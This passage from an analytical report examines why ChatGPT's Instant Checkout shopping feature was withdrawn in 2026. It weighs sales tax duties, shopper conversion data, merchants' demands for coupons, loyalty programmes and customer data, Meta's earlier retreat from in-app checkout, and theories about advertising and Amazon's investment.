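| $100,000 or 200 transactions (many states) | 200 | $10,000 | $400 |
| $100,000 (Arizona) | 2,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| $250,000 (Alabama) | 5,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| $500,000 and 100 transactions (New York) | 10,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 |

Once a platform passes a threshold, it has to register with the state, charge the right rate on each order, file regular returns and keep records in case of an audit. According to Stripe's guide, the rate can combine state, county, city and special-district taxes and can depend on the type of product. A few thousand dollars in fees from orders in a state would cover little of the cost of this work.

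The work of sales tax compliance does not grow in proportion to sales, however. OpenAI would need a registration and a set of returns in a state whether it earned $4,000 or $4 million in fees there. Compliance was expensive only relative to Instant Checkout's very small sales, and would have been an ordinary business expense if the product had sold as much as OpenAI hoped.

OpenAI could also have bought much of the technology. Stripe's tax product monitors sales against each state's threshold and calculates the tax, and Stripe says it lets a platform collect the correct amount in every US state without building its own system. In Crowdfund Insider's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT Reflects Enormous Challenge* (2026), Chris Jones, the payments consultant who defended the 4% fee, says companies can work together to improve how they handle fraud, tax and payment flows, while accurate product data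 and live stock information will take longer.

Buying software would have solved only part of the problem. Under ACP, the merchant charged the customer the full total, including tax, so the merchant held the tax money. To remit it, OpenAI would have had to split the payment, recover the tax from the merchant afterwards, or get the merchant to pay on its behalf. It would also have needed to know each item's product type, which depended on the product data that OpenAI and Shopify were already struggling with. A company could reasonably spend some months deciding between these options, especially if it was also redesigning its payment system.

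### Sending the buyer to the shop's own checkout

The simplest way to avoid having to collect sales tax was to stop handling the purchase. Bal writes that if an app only gathers information and then redirects the user to the merchant's checkout page, the merchant is likely to remain the seller for tax purposes. The app may still look like a place where sellers list their goods, but it no longer has a role in the payment, and most states require both before they make a platform collect the tax.

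OpenAI made roughly this change in March, when it returned the checkout to the shops. The *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 3 June, also fit the smaller role. They cover the product information that shops send to ChatGPT and contain no arrangements for payment or sales tax. The answer is less certain for apps inside ChatGPT than for links to a shop's website, because Bal warns that small differences in how an app authorises payment can change it.

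The effect on OpenAI's tax position is poor evidence that it withdrew the checkout to avoid the tax, because the effect would have been the same whatever the motive. OpenAI did not mention tax when it explained the decision. If The Information was right that a new system for storing card details was due by the end of March, OpenAI was still investing in payments only weeks before it gave up the checkout, when the tax question was already open.

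### Whether the tax gap held Instant Checkout back

There is no sign that the tax problem prevented any sales. Etsy was already remitting sales tax on its sellers' orders, and nobody has reported that OpenAI blocked purchases in particular states or that customers abandoned their carts because of tax. Shoppers would have had no reason to know that OpenAI's staff were undecided.

The Information's suggestion that tax would become a problem as ChatGPT added big brands is more plausible, but Walmart had begun selling through the feature three months before The Information's report. Large retailers have tax departments and already collect sales tax in most states, so they were best able to meet ACP's requirements for merchants. Gehan had thought large retailers might hand OpenAI more of the transaction, but those that worked with it after March kept payment on their own systems.

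Tax is more likely to have slowed the addition of small Shopify merchants, for whom it was hardest to determine who owed the tax. The timing allows for this, since OpenAI was undecided while Shopify's rollout was stalled. But The Information attributed that delay to product data. Google's and Microsoft's checkouts were also short of Shopify merchants, and nobody has reported that sales tax was holding them back. Tax may have been one reason for OpenAI's caution, but no one involved has said so.

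Collecting tax would have been a bigger obstacle abroad. OpenAI had promised to expand to more regions, and under European Union rules a platform can count as the seller for value-added tax. This applies, for example, to imports worth up to €150 and to goods of any value that a business based outside the EU sells to EU consumers through the platform. OpenAI only offered Instant Checkout in the United States, so these rules cannot explain why it failed.

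The tax gap may instead have been mainly a sign of low sales. A platform below a state's threshold has no duty to collect there, so OpenAI could put off the decision while it was selling very little. The fees from so few orders could not justify a tax department anyway. Landymore's article in Futurism lists tax compliance among the storefront duties that OpenAI had little incentive to take on while so few people were completing purchases.

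It is still an inference, because OpenAI has not published its sales by state. In states that count transactions, 200 orders a year would have been enough to trigger the duty to collect sales tax. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT could have passed that number in a large state even if the checkout was doing badly. The open tax question is weak evidence of how much Instant Checkout sold, but it does suggest that sales tax was still not urgent enough for OpenAI to settle five months after launch, which would be surprising if the business had been growing fast.

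### IDC's argument that OpenAI lacked the foundations of a commerce platform

Gerry Murray of the research firm IDC makes a broader argument, without discussing sales tax, in *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026), published on 18 March. Murray argues that OpenAI could neither be a commerce platform nor work effectively as a middleman. According to the article, a platform needs millions of product listings, relationships with merchants, records of past transactions, delivery systems and customer data, which take years to accumulate even if AI can write the software in months.

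Murray thinks OpenAI would have to own or control at least one of three things: data on sellers and their stock, data on customers and what they buy, or detailed records of how people use and search for products. The article suggests OpenAI could get them by buying a company such as Etsy, the grocery-delivery company Instacart or the marketing-software company Klaviyo. Murray argues that without such assets, OpenAI depends on marketplaces that can limit its access or build their own AI assistants. Amazon, for example, had blocked ChatGPT and other AI apps from its product data, according to The Decoder.

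Instant Checkout left most of these things to the merchants, which weakens this argument. Murray gives good reasons why OpenAI could not quickly become another Shopify, but says less about why a middleman with hundreds of millions of users should fail. The two roles can overlap on sales tax, because state law can give a middleman some of a marketplace's duties once it takes part in the payment.

Several payments analysts disagreed that OpenAI needed to build all this. In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, Aaron McPherson of AFM Consulting predicts that AI agents will soon be able to use websites designed for people, so AI companies will not need their own connections to shops. Richard Crone, another consultant, thinks OpenAI's advantage comes before checkout, in knowing what shoppers want and how they decide. On that view, OpenAI can earn money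 by sending customers to shops and let the shops handle checkout.

However, McPherson's testing partly supports Murray. Google's Gemini was the only chatbot McPherson found that could integrate purchases at the time, which McPherson attributed to Google Shopping's existing product catalogues, prices and connections to merchants. Murray says OpenAI lacked assets of this kind. But even Gemini offered few merchants and a limited selection of products, so these assets were not enough to make buying through a chatbot common.

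## The explanation that people shopped in ChatGPT but paid elsewhere

The popular idea that shoppers browsed in ChatGPT and paid elsewhere comes from one unnamed person, who told The Information that OpenAI's staff had seen users researching products in the chatbot but not buying there.

OpenAI has not published a study supporting the remark, though people who repeat it often call it OpenAI's "user research". The remark came with no sample, figures or explanation of how staff reached their conclusion. They may have analysed usage data or simply noticed that sales were low. The Decoder attributed the claim to a source in its article but stated it as fact in the headline. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) repeated it three weeks later and added that several people involved said the checkout had not driven sales, but did not explain how OpenAI knew what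 users were doing. The exact conversion and cart-abandonment rates that circulate on software vendors' blogs have no known primary source.

The source's remark that users weren't buying through the chatbot also doesn't establish that they bought the same goods elsewhere, or that they would have ignored a "Buy" button if they had seen one. So few shops had joined that most products had no button, and people looking at those products could not have paid in the chat.

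A proper test would count, among shoppers who saw a "Buy" button, how many used it and how many went to the shop's website instead. OpenAI could presumably calculate this from its own records but has not published the figures, and the independent evidence is less direct.

### How much shopping took place in ChatGPT

There is good evidence that people researched products in ChatGPT. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* reported that 18% of the adults in the firm's online panel were already using ChatGPT to shop for discretionary products when Instant Checkout launched. Forrester took this as an early sign that people wanted to shop through "answer engines", its term for tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

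Forrester surveyed online adults in the United States in December 2025, while the checkout was running. In the previous month, 35% of Gen Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Gen X had used ChatGPT to search for products, compared with less than 10% of older generations. A third of younger adults is a large number of potential customers, although Forrester called adoption "relatively low".

In its next survey, in March 2026, Forrester asked online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used answer engines how they used them. The two most common uses were asking general questions and researching products, and the least common was completing a purchase. The results closely match the anonymous account and do not depend on it.

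Forrester gave no percentages or sample size for this survey. The British and Canadian respondents could not have used Instant Checkout, and Americans could use it for only some products, so the result partly reflects how little people could buy in a chatbot.

Economists at OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming studied what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes their September 2025 paper as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the researchers had a language model categorise nearly a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Among other things, they asked it whether each message was about what products to buy.

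*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) cites the OpenAI paper's finding that 2.1% of conversations involved products people could buy. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had one conversation a week, that would be nearly 15 million conversations about products, though many would take place outside the United States. People were shopping in ChatGPT, so an absence of shoppers doesn't explain why Instant Checkout failed, but far fewer than 700 million people were using it to shop. The study's data ended three months before the launch, so it can't show whether those shoppers would have paid in the chat.

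### Whether people went on to buy from shops

It is harder to find out what people did after they left ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used ten months of household browsing records and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from it in that period. These figures cover all uses of ChatGPT, so they do not show how many shoppers clicked, but they suggest that clicks capture little of what people do with its answers.

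GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) explains why some sales are missing from the data. Suppose two people ask a chatbot which monitor fits a shallow desk. One follows the link to check the measurements, while the other opens the retailer's app and types in the model number. Both used the chatbot's advice, but only the first appears in the referral statistics. The usual data therefore cannot show how many people research in a chatbot and then pay elsewhere without clicking a link.

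Kaiser and Schulze provide the most detailed evidence from before the launch on people who did click. They analysed sales data from 973 shopping websites for the year ending in early August 2025. The data included about 50,000 purchases by visitors who had followed a ChatGPT link and more than 160 million by other visitors. It came from Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser.

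In the last six months of the data, about 1.1% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.5% of all visits. These averages mix very different websites. After adjustment for the site, device and month, visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT. Visitors from affiliate links, which earn a commission for the site that carries them, were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT.

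Shortly before Instant Checkout launched, people arriving from ChatGPT were less likely than most visitors to buy, even on the shop's own website. This counts against the idea that they were willing to buy as long as they could pay elsewhere. But the study credited each sale to the last link the customer followed. Someone who chose a product in ChatGPT and later typed in the shop's address counted as a direct visitor, so the study probably understates ChatGPT's influence.

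The pattern changed at about the time of the launch, according to data from Adobe, a software company that tracks visits and sales on retail websites. Adobe compares visitors who follow a link from any AI tool with all other visitors. Its 2025 figures appear in Dynamic Business and Adobe's *AI driven traffic surges across industries*, and its 2026 figures in Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*, GeekRadar and Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

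| Period | Conversion rate of AI visitors, compared with other visitors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 23% lower | Dynamic Business |
| August 2025 | 9% lower | Dynamic Business |
| September 2025 | 5% higher | Dynamic Business |
| Holiday season 2025 | 31% higher | Adobe |
| July 2026 | 60% higher | Chief Marketer |
| September 2026 | 90% higher | GeekRadar |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher | Adobe |

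These figures are compatible with Kaiser and Schulze's results. Their data ended when Adobe was also finding that AI visitors bought less often than others, and they too saw the AI visitors' conversion rate rising. Revenue per visit shifted in the same direction. By mid-2026, a visit from an AI tool brought a retailer 53% more revenue than other visits, according to Adobe's *Q3 2026 AI Sourced Traffic Insights* (2026), whereas a year earlier other visits had been worth 128% more.

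While Instant Checkout was running, people who followed a link from an AI tool to a shop's website were more likely than other visitors to buy something there. This is good evidence that some people researched with AI and paid elsewhere.

It is weaker evidence that they preferred to pay elsewhere. People may click through only when they have already decided to buy, which would raise the conversion rate whatever they thought of paying in a chat. Adobe also would not tell Chief Marketer the actual conversion rates, so a 60% advantage could mean 8% against 5%, or 0.8% against 0.5%. AI assistants also accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in November 2026, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

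Adobe's data doesn't include purchases made inside ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the same shoppers would have used a "Buy" button. The best-known direct comparison comes from Walmart, whose products sold much worse inside ChatGPT than through links to its website.

Surveys can detect purchases that never involved a click. In July 2026, the marketing software company Semrush surveyed 2,338 US adults, and 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. An equal share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, warns that the answers are people's recollections of all their chatbot use. They do not show what share of shopping conversations end in a sale.

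PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that nearly 50 million US adults begin their product research with AI, and that 39 million have moved away from the channel where they started. The report came out in September 2026, six months after OpenAI gave up Instant Checkout. By then, many ChatGPT users had to leave it to pay, so the 39 million figure is weak evidence of what they would have preferred.

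### Why shoppers might prefer to pay at the shop

People are more willing to take shopping advice from AI than to let it handle the purchase. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Commentators have offered several reasons for this reluctance, some much better supported than others.

One possible reason is that shoppers already have their cards and addresses saved elsewhere. A regular Walmart customer can often pay on its website without entering anything. In ChatGPT, only subscribers already had a card on file, and they make up about 5% of users, according to The Decoder. Most of the rest would have had to type in a card number or use a service such as Apple Pay, which is quick for people who have already set it up. Nobody has published how many shoppers gave up at this step.

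The closest measurement is of attitudes. PYMNTS's *AI Has Won the Shopping Trip. Not the Wallet* (2026) reports that half of consumers have bought something with AI's help, but only 14% would trust an AI app to hold their payment card. The figures appear in an announcement for a PYMNTS event, without a sample size. They suggest many people would have hesitated to save a card in ChatGPT, although shoppers sometimes use services they say they distrust.

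Another proposed reason is that people prefer to buy from a seller they know. Clayton Nelson, an Expedia executive, told Modern Retail that customers want to book with a brand they trust rather than inside an AI platform. Nelson gave no supporting figures, and Expedia benefits when travellers book on its own sites.

PYMNTS's *Shoppers Would Send AI Agents to Marketplaces Over Brand Sites* (2026) gives some support to the general idea. In its survey, 40% of consumers said they would send an AI agent to a marketplace even if prices and shipping were identical elsewhere. But Instant Checkout mostly sold products from Etsy and Walmart, which Americans already knew well. If trust was the problem, shoppers probably distrusted ChatGPT as a place to pay more than they distrusted the shops. Kaiser and Schulze mention trust and privacy as possible reasons why visitors from ChatGPT bought less often,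 but did not test either.

Shoppers may also worry about getting help if something goes wrong. Nelson made this argument too, saying that Expedia's customers know they will have support. Instant Checkout users had some reason to worry, because guest buyers could not ask Etsy to step in, but this could only have deterred those who knew about it before they paid. No published survey has asked users whether they were concerned about support, so this explanation remains untested.

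Other evidence suggests that people want to compare products before paying. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing company Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their 2026 holiday shopping. Comparing prices tied with finding deals and summarising promotions as the most popular use. PYMNTS found that 83% of people who used AI for product research changed at least one decision because of it, such as which brand to buy or which retailer to use. Many people are evidently still deciding what to buy and where while they talk to a chatbot.

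That alone does not explain why they would leave, because ChatGPT can compare products in the chat. Adobe found that on Cyber Monday 2025, while Instant Checkout was running, visitors from AI tools spent 36% more time browsing shops' websites than other visitors did. A year later they spent 94% more time and viewed 47% more pages. This suggests that many people still wanted to look around the shop after getting a chatbot's advice, a step that a "Buy" button in the chat would have skipped.

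Adobe measured how long people browsed but not why. They may have been comparing prices, reading reviews, checking a size or looking for other things to buy. Kaiser and Schulze found in the earlier data that visitors from ChatGPT viewed fewer pages than visitors from almost any other source, so the long visits may be recent.

Kaiser and Schulze's results also suggest that a checkout button didn't suit what ChatGPT did best. On websites in complex categories, such as vehicles, finance and business services, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from unpaid search results or email. They did worse in simpler categories. Shoppers are most likely to want a chatbot's help with purchases that take a lot of thought, which are the ones they are least likely to complete with a quick tap. Instant Checkout began with Etsy goods such as vases and keychains, which are easy to buy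 on impulse but need little research.

This is only suggestive, because the researchers classified whole websites, not individual products, and a "purchase" can mean different things in different categories. They also thought Instant Checkout might help by making simple purchases easier.

### Whether shoppers needed more time

The main reply to this explanation is that people had only just begun to shop with AI and were not yet used to paying in a chat. Andy Szanger, director of strategy at the technology company CDW, called Instant Checkout "a failure of sequence" in Retail Brew's *Why agentic shopping adoption remains low despite the hype*, meaning that OpenAI had confused what the technology could do with what consumers were ready for. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that ChatGPT was still a new channel for many shoppers, so it was not necessarily surprising that they weren't clamouring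 to buy there.

Retail Brew supports the argument with a survey by the logistics company Radial, in which 58% of consumers said they would be open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had tried it. The gap could exist because people had not yet formed the habit, but it could also exist because too few products were available or because people are more open to the idea in a survey than in practice.

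There is better evidence from elsewhere that shopping habits can change within months. Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy over the year they studied. The gap between them and visitors from other sources was also smaller on websites with younger or more technically minded visitors, so the researchers suggested that people were learning to use chatbots for shopping. In Adobe's data, visitors from AI services were 23% less likely to buy than others in July 2025 and 60% more likely a year later.

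However, people increasingly got into the habit of following a link and paying on the shop's website. Given time, those who became comfortable with ChatGPT's recommendations might have started paying in the chat, or they might equally have found clicking a link easy enough and seen no reason to change.

For five months, Instant Checkout offered only one-item purchases from a few shops, so it is a weak test of whether people will ever pay in a chatbot. It is a better test of whether strong demand already existed. Etsy alone had millions of eligible items and ChatGPT had a huge audience, so strong demand should have produced some sign even with so few shops.

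Demand was still hard to judge at the end of 2026, when AI agents could complete whole purchases for people. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied that the technology was three months old and that people who used it seemed to be coming back.

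Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on data from the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, reports 197 times as many orders from AI agents as in the 2025 peak season. Such fast growth fits the habit argument, but it started from so few orders that it is weak evidence of how many people will eventually want to buy this way.

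## OpenAI's explanation that the checkout lacked flexibility

OpenAI described the end of Instant Checkout in two ways in March 2026. Early in the month, a spokesperson said Instant Checkout was moving to apps, "where purchases can happen more seamlessly". On 24 March, the company wrote that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide".

The first statement is mostly about convenience and explains very little. OpenAI had also called Instant Checkout "seamless" at launch, and it did not say what had proved awkward about it. It was also unclear whether apps would be smoother, since most retailers' apps appeared to send customers to the retailer's own website to pay, according to Forrester.

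The second statement is about merchants. Just before the sentence on flexibility, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to offer them "options for how they convert consumers", meaning how they turn people who look at a product into buyers. The flexibility that Instant Checkout lacked was therefore merchants' freedom to sell in their own way, with their own offers and payment pages.

The two statements are more consistent than they look. On 11 March, a week after the first report and nearly two weeks before OpenAI's blog post, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that apps would give merchants greater control over the purchasing experience, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

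The role of apps did change. In early March, Instant Checkout was moving into apps. By 24 March, apps were an option for merchants who wanted to experiment, and the normal arrangement was the merchant's own checkout.

Shopify may be part of the reason. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) describes an email telling merchants that buyers would soon "complete purchases inside ChatGPT", although most would pay on the merchant's own store. The Information reported the same day that Shopify had no plans to build a ChatGPT app. An apps-only policy would have excluded most of the merchants OpenAI had promised to add.

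### What retailers said was missing

OpenAI never listed the options it had failed to offer. The closest thing to a list comes from a senior executive at a large specialty retailer, who told Modern Retail in October 2025 that to be "ready for prime time", Instant Checkout would need live stock tracking, coupons, promotions, customer data, a link to the retailer's loyalty programme, and store pick-up. This is one unnamed person's view, but the executive gave it within about a month of the launch, before the feature failed. Modern Retail concluded that Instant Checkout "never got there".

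Suppose a clothing chain sells a jacket for $60, and a customer has a 20% coupon from the chain's emails that lowers the price to $48. If the checkout in ChatGPT has nowhere to enter the code, the customer can either pay the extra $12 or go to the chain's website. The chain probably still makes the sale, but on its website instead of through ChatGPT.

Promotions often encourage customers to place bigger orders. If a chain offers free delivery on orders of $75 or more, a customer buying a $60 jacket has a reason to add a $15 T-shirt. A checkout that takes one item at a time doesn't allow this. Walmart made a related complaint that its customers did not want to buy one item separately from the rest of their cart.

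A loyalty programme helps only if the shop recognises the customer. A member might have $10 in points to spend or be entitled to a lower price, but a guest gets neither. This was a problem for Instant Checkout because a chain's regular customers, who are probably the most willing to buy from it on impulse, could also lose the most in points and discounts by paying in the chat.

Store pick-up suits someone who needs a jacket tonight or doesn't want to pay for delivery. It requires stock figures for each branch, which are harder to keep accurate than a single figure for a warehouse. On 24 March, OpenAI still listed local availability among the features ACP would support "over time". Up-to-date stock figures matter for delivery orders too, since a coupon is no use if the jacket has already sold out.

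Customer data mostly affects later sales. If the chain knows who bought the jacket and has permission to write to them, it can send them a coupon. If it makes $10 on the jacket and the average customer comes back for two more purchases like it, $20 of the $30 profit comes after the first sale. A chain that cannot follow up may therefore lose more than it gains from the order.

The history of ACP supports OpenAI's claim that the first version was limited. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) lists only two specifications in the first release, one for checkout and one for delegated payment. Support for discount codes came later, as the first of the standard's optional extensions, which let sellers add features without changing the core checkout. Stripe's version list shows that extensions and discounts arrived in the 30 January 2026 release, about five weeks before OpenAI changed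 its plans.

A shop's server could already take a discount off the cart, and the discount extension added a way to handle discount codes. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Extensions* explains that ChatGPT, or another agent, sends the shopper's codes to the shop, which replies with the discounts it has applied and its reasons for rejecting any other codes. The page mentions loyalty only as an example of something an extension could add. Shoppers could use a feature added to the standard only if both ChatGPT and the shop supported it.

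Stripe, which had an interest in presenting the checkout favourably, has acknowledged similar gaps. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Sadanani writes for Stripe that sellers quickly run into trouble when AI agents have to work with live catalogues, stock, fraud systems and customer support. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, the lessons also include the difficulty of controlling a brand on someone else's platform and the lack of identity and loyalty features when people buy more or less as guests.

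The checkout did lack features, but this explains its slow start better than OpenAI's decision to stop it. OpenAI and Stripe were adding the missing features, and a further version of ACP, dated 17 April, covered carts and orders. If coupons and carts had been the only problem, OpenAI could have kept the checkout open and added them.

### Who controls the customer

Many retailers would have had doubts about Instant Checkout even with every feature on the list, because they wanted customers to come to them. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, described the retailer's view to Modern Retail: "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base". Cohen said a retailer wants to show shoppers its other products. If it only ships what they have already chosen, it becomes a "commodity-based business" that any other shop with the same item and price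 could replace.

Losing add-on sales can cost a shop about as much as OpenAI's fee. Suppose one customer in five would add a $20 item on the shop's own website, and the shop keeps 40% of the price as profit. Each order that moves into the chat then costs the shop an average of $4 in sales, or $1.60 in profit, compared with OpenAI's 4% fee of $2 on a $50 order. An early guide in Search Engine Land said that tools for suggesting related goods or more expensive versions were "still being defined".

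Etsy had sold through Instant Checkout since its launch. Its spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company was working on a ChatGPT app that would highlight its sellers and their original items, and that the app would give it more control than Instant Checkout's template. Instacart objected that a grocery order can contain dozens of items, and that it wants to account for substitutions, diets and budgets before the customer pays.

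In its launch post, OpenAI had promised that merchants would keep "full control of their payments, systems, and customer relationships". It also told users that data sharing would be "minimal", with shops receiving only what they needed to complete the order.

Both promises can be true if the customer relationship begins when the order arrives. But by then the customer had already decided what to buy in a conversation with ChatGPT. The clothing chain would learn that someone had bought a jacket, but not that they had asked for something waterproof for a walking holiday and might also need boots. On its own website, it could have seen what they searched for and suggested boots.

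OpenAI could not give merchants all the customer data they wanted while also promising shoppers that it would share as little as possible. Retailers see the withheld data as a loss, but many shoppers would want it kept private.

TechInformed points out that the merchant was legally the seller both before and after the change in March. The change gave merchants back the payment page and the chance to sell customers something else there, but not control over how ChatGPT presents their goods. ChatGPT may still simplify a product's title, add a label such as "Budget-friendly", or show a price that doesn't yet reflect the merchant's latest update.

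At least one large retailer thought the problem was OpenAI's version of chatbot checkout rather than the whole idea. On 24 March, the day OpenAI published its explanation, the clothing company Gap said it would sell inside Google's Gemini. According to Forrester, Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, gave merchants more control than ACP. Five days earlier, Google had added a shopping cart to its standard and a way to link customers' loyalty accounts. Gap's checkout was still in testing, so the company was judging the design rather than sales results.

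### Meta's earlier retreat from in-app checkout

Meta had already made a similar change on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, it announced that all shops on the two platforms would have to use its own checkout by 24 April 2024, according to Value Added Resource's *Meta Phases Out Native Checkout Experience For Facebook & Instagram Shops*. In June 2025, it reversed this policy and said it would send buyers to the shops' websites. PPC Land reports that Meta expected most shops to have moved by the end of August, a month before OpenAI launched Instant Checkout.

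Meta's reasons were close to the ones retailers gave for disliking Instant Checkout. Its developer instructions, *Migrate to Simplified Version of Shops Ads API*, say that buyers will still find products and fill their carts on Facebook and Instagram but will always pay on the advertiser's website, where they will find more payment methods, bundles and other ways to increase the order, and "rich brand storytelling elements".

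Meta's decision makes OpenAI's explanation more believable. Meta had run shops on Facebook since 2020, had an enormous audience and could force merchants to use its checkout, yet it still decided that merchants would do better with their own checkouts. The problem was evidently not limited to chatbots or to a hurried first version. But Meta's instructions include no sales figures, so they are evidence of what the company thought merchants wanted, not of how many sales were lost because of the missing features.

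### What OpenAI left out

In its 24 March post, OpenAI said that the checkout lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer, but did not say that this had kept shops or shoppers away. It gave no figures for sales or for the number of merchants, and it did not mention sales tax.

The omissions matter because hardly anyone seems to have used the product. Forrester found that US consumers' adoption of Instant Checkout was "low and stagnant from debut to discontinuation". A company may find it less embarrassing to say that it wanted to give its partners more options than to say that few people bought anything.

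OpenAI's explanation may still be sincere, but it is broad enough to cover most of the other explanations. Once shops used their own checkouts, they could offer coupons and loyalty points. OpenAI no longer had to connect each shop to its checkout and was less likely to owe sales tax. Digital Commerce 360 interpreted OpenAI's early March statement in roughly this way, suggesting that retailers' own apps might handle stock, tax and changing prices better. OpenAI has not said which of these problems mattered most.

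### Whether advertising was the real reason

Some commentators have suggested that OpenAI had reasons it did not mention, including advertising, which it was developing as another source of income. Search Engine Land noted that advertisements could become a more important way for OpenAI to make money from shopping if people paid outside ChatGPT. The Decoder expected users who do not pay for ChatGPT to see more advertisements, now that OpenAI was giving up some or all of its sales commissions.

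The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose 100 people look at a $50 product in ChatGPT and one buys it there. With a 4% fee, OpenAI earns $2, or two cents for each person who looked. An advertisement that brought in more than two cents per person would earn OpenAI more, and OpenAI would get that money even if nobody bought anything.

OpenAI could have both sold advertisements and taken commissions, and a checkout in the chat would have shown advertisers which advertisements led to sales. Search Engine Land and The Decoder discussed what might follow from the withdrawal, but neither had evidence that advertising had caused it.

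Meta's history is the best argument for the theory, but it also provides evidence against it. PPC Land inferred that Meta had put advertising revenue ahead of transaction fees. Meta's instructions lend this some support, since Meta wrote in them that the change would help businesses get the most out of their advertisements. But Meta has since brought a checkout back, so a company that depends on advertising can evidently still want people to pay inside its app. Stripe has announced that people who tap "Buy now" on some Facebook advertisements can pay without leaving the app, using details they have saved with Meta. Businesses choose whether to take part, and the system runs on ACP.

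### Whether Amazon's investment was the real reason

The other suggestion is that Amazon's investment in OpenAI influenced the change of plan. On 27 February 2026, five days before The Information reported the change, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at first and the rest when certain conditions were met. The Decoder thought Amazon probably wanted to steer ChatGPT's users toward its own store.

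Forrester has developed this idea furthest. It considered the investment and the withdrawal alongside a third event on 11 March, when Amazon began accepting product feeds from merchants for Shop Direct, which lists goods Amazon does not sell itself. Forrester suggested that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon "buy" button, or that OpenAI might use Amazon's inventory data. It presented these as possible scenarios and said it did not know what would happen.

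The published terms of OpenAI's deal with Amazon don't mention shopping in ChatGPT. As OpenAI (2026) described them, they mostly concern computing. OpenAI would expand an existing cloud agreement by $100 billion over eight years and use Amazon's chips, and Amazon would sell businesses OpenAI's software for managing AI agents. The term closest to retail is a plan to develop custom models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Amazon could use those models in Rufus, its shopping chatbot, but that would help people shop on Amazon rather than in ChatGPT.

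The close dates are weak evidence. A $50 billion investment usually takes more than a week to negotiate, so OpenAI must have known about it for some time before the announcement, and the five-day gap does not establish when it decided to drop the checkout. Instant Checkout was also in difficulty well before then, as The Information had reported in January that problems with product data were delaying the rollout.

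OpenAI then kept working with Amazon's competitors, including Walmart, Target and Best Buy, which fits poorly with the theory that Amazon invested to take over shopping in ChatGPT.

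## What the Etsy and Walmart results say about the rival explanations

Low sales fit nearly every explanation of why Instant Checkout failed, so they can't show which one is right. The number of purchases depends on three quantities multiplied together:

purchases = shopping conversations × share that show a buyable item × share of those that end in a purchase

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have one million shopping conversations with ChatGPT. If 1% of them show a buyable item, meaning a product with a "Buy" button in the chat, and 3% of those end in a purchase, the checkout makes 300 sales. It also makes 300 sales if 30% show a buyable item but only 0.1% of those end in a purchase.

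The remedy depends on how many people who see a buy button go on to buy. If 3% do, OpenAI mainly needs more shops, and raising the share of conversations with a buyable item from 1% to 30% would increase sales from 300 to 9,000 per million conversations. If only 0.1% do, doubling the share of conversations with a buyable item from 30% to 60% would bring sales to 600 per million, still very few. OpenAI has not published the share of conversations with a buyable item or the share of people who buy after seeing the button.

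A low purchase rate has at least two possible causes that would produce the same sales figures. Shoppers may not want to pay in a chatbot at all, or they may be willing to but dislike this particular checkout.

Etsy and Walmart are the most useful cases because each had far more to sell than the dozen or so Shopify merchants. Both also already collected sales tax, so the tax problem can't explain their results.

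### Etsy had millions of items and few sales

Etsy had millions of items in the checkout from the start, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail in March 2026 that the company had not seen a large volume of sales through it. If a lack of things to buy had been the only problem, Etsy should have sold much more.

The spokesperson gave no number, however, and sales that would be "large" for a single shop could be small for Etsy. PYMNTS's *Etsy Looks to Agentic AI and Mobile to Restart Growth* reports that Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told analysts that traffic from AI services in the last quarter of 2025 was about 15 times the level a year earlier, but still less than 1% of the total. Sales from such a small channel would look minor to Etsy even if those visitors bought as readily as anyone else. PYMNTS's *Etsy Uses AI to Fix Its Discovery Problem* describes a later call on which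 Patel Goyal still ranked this traffic as the smallest of the three parts of Etsy's AI work.

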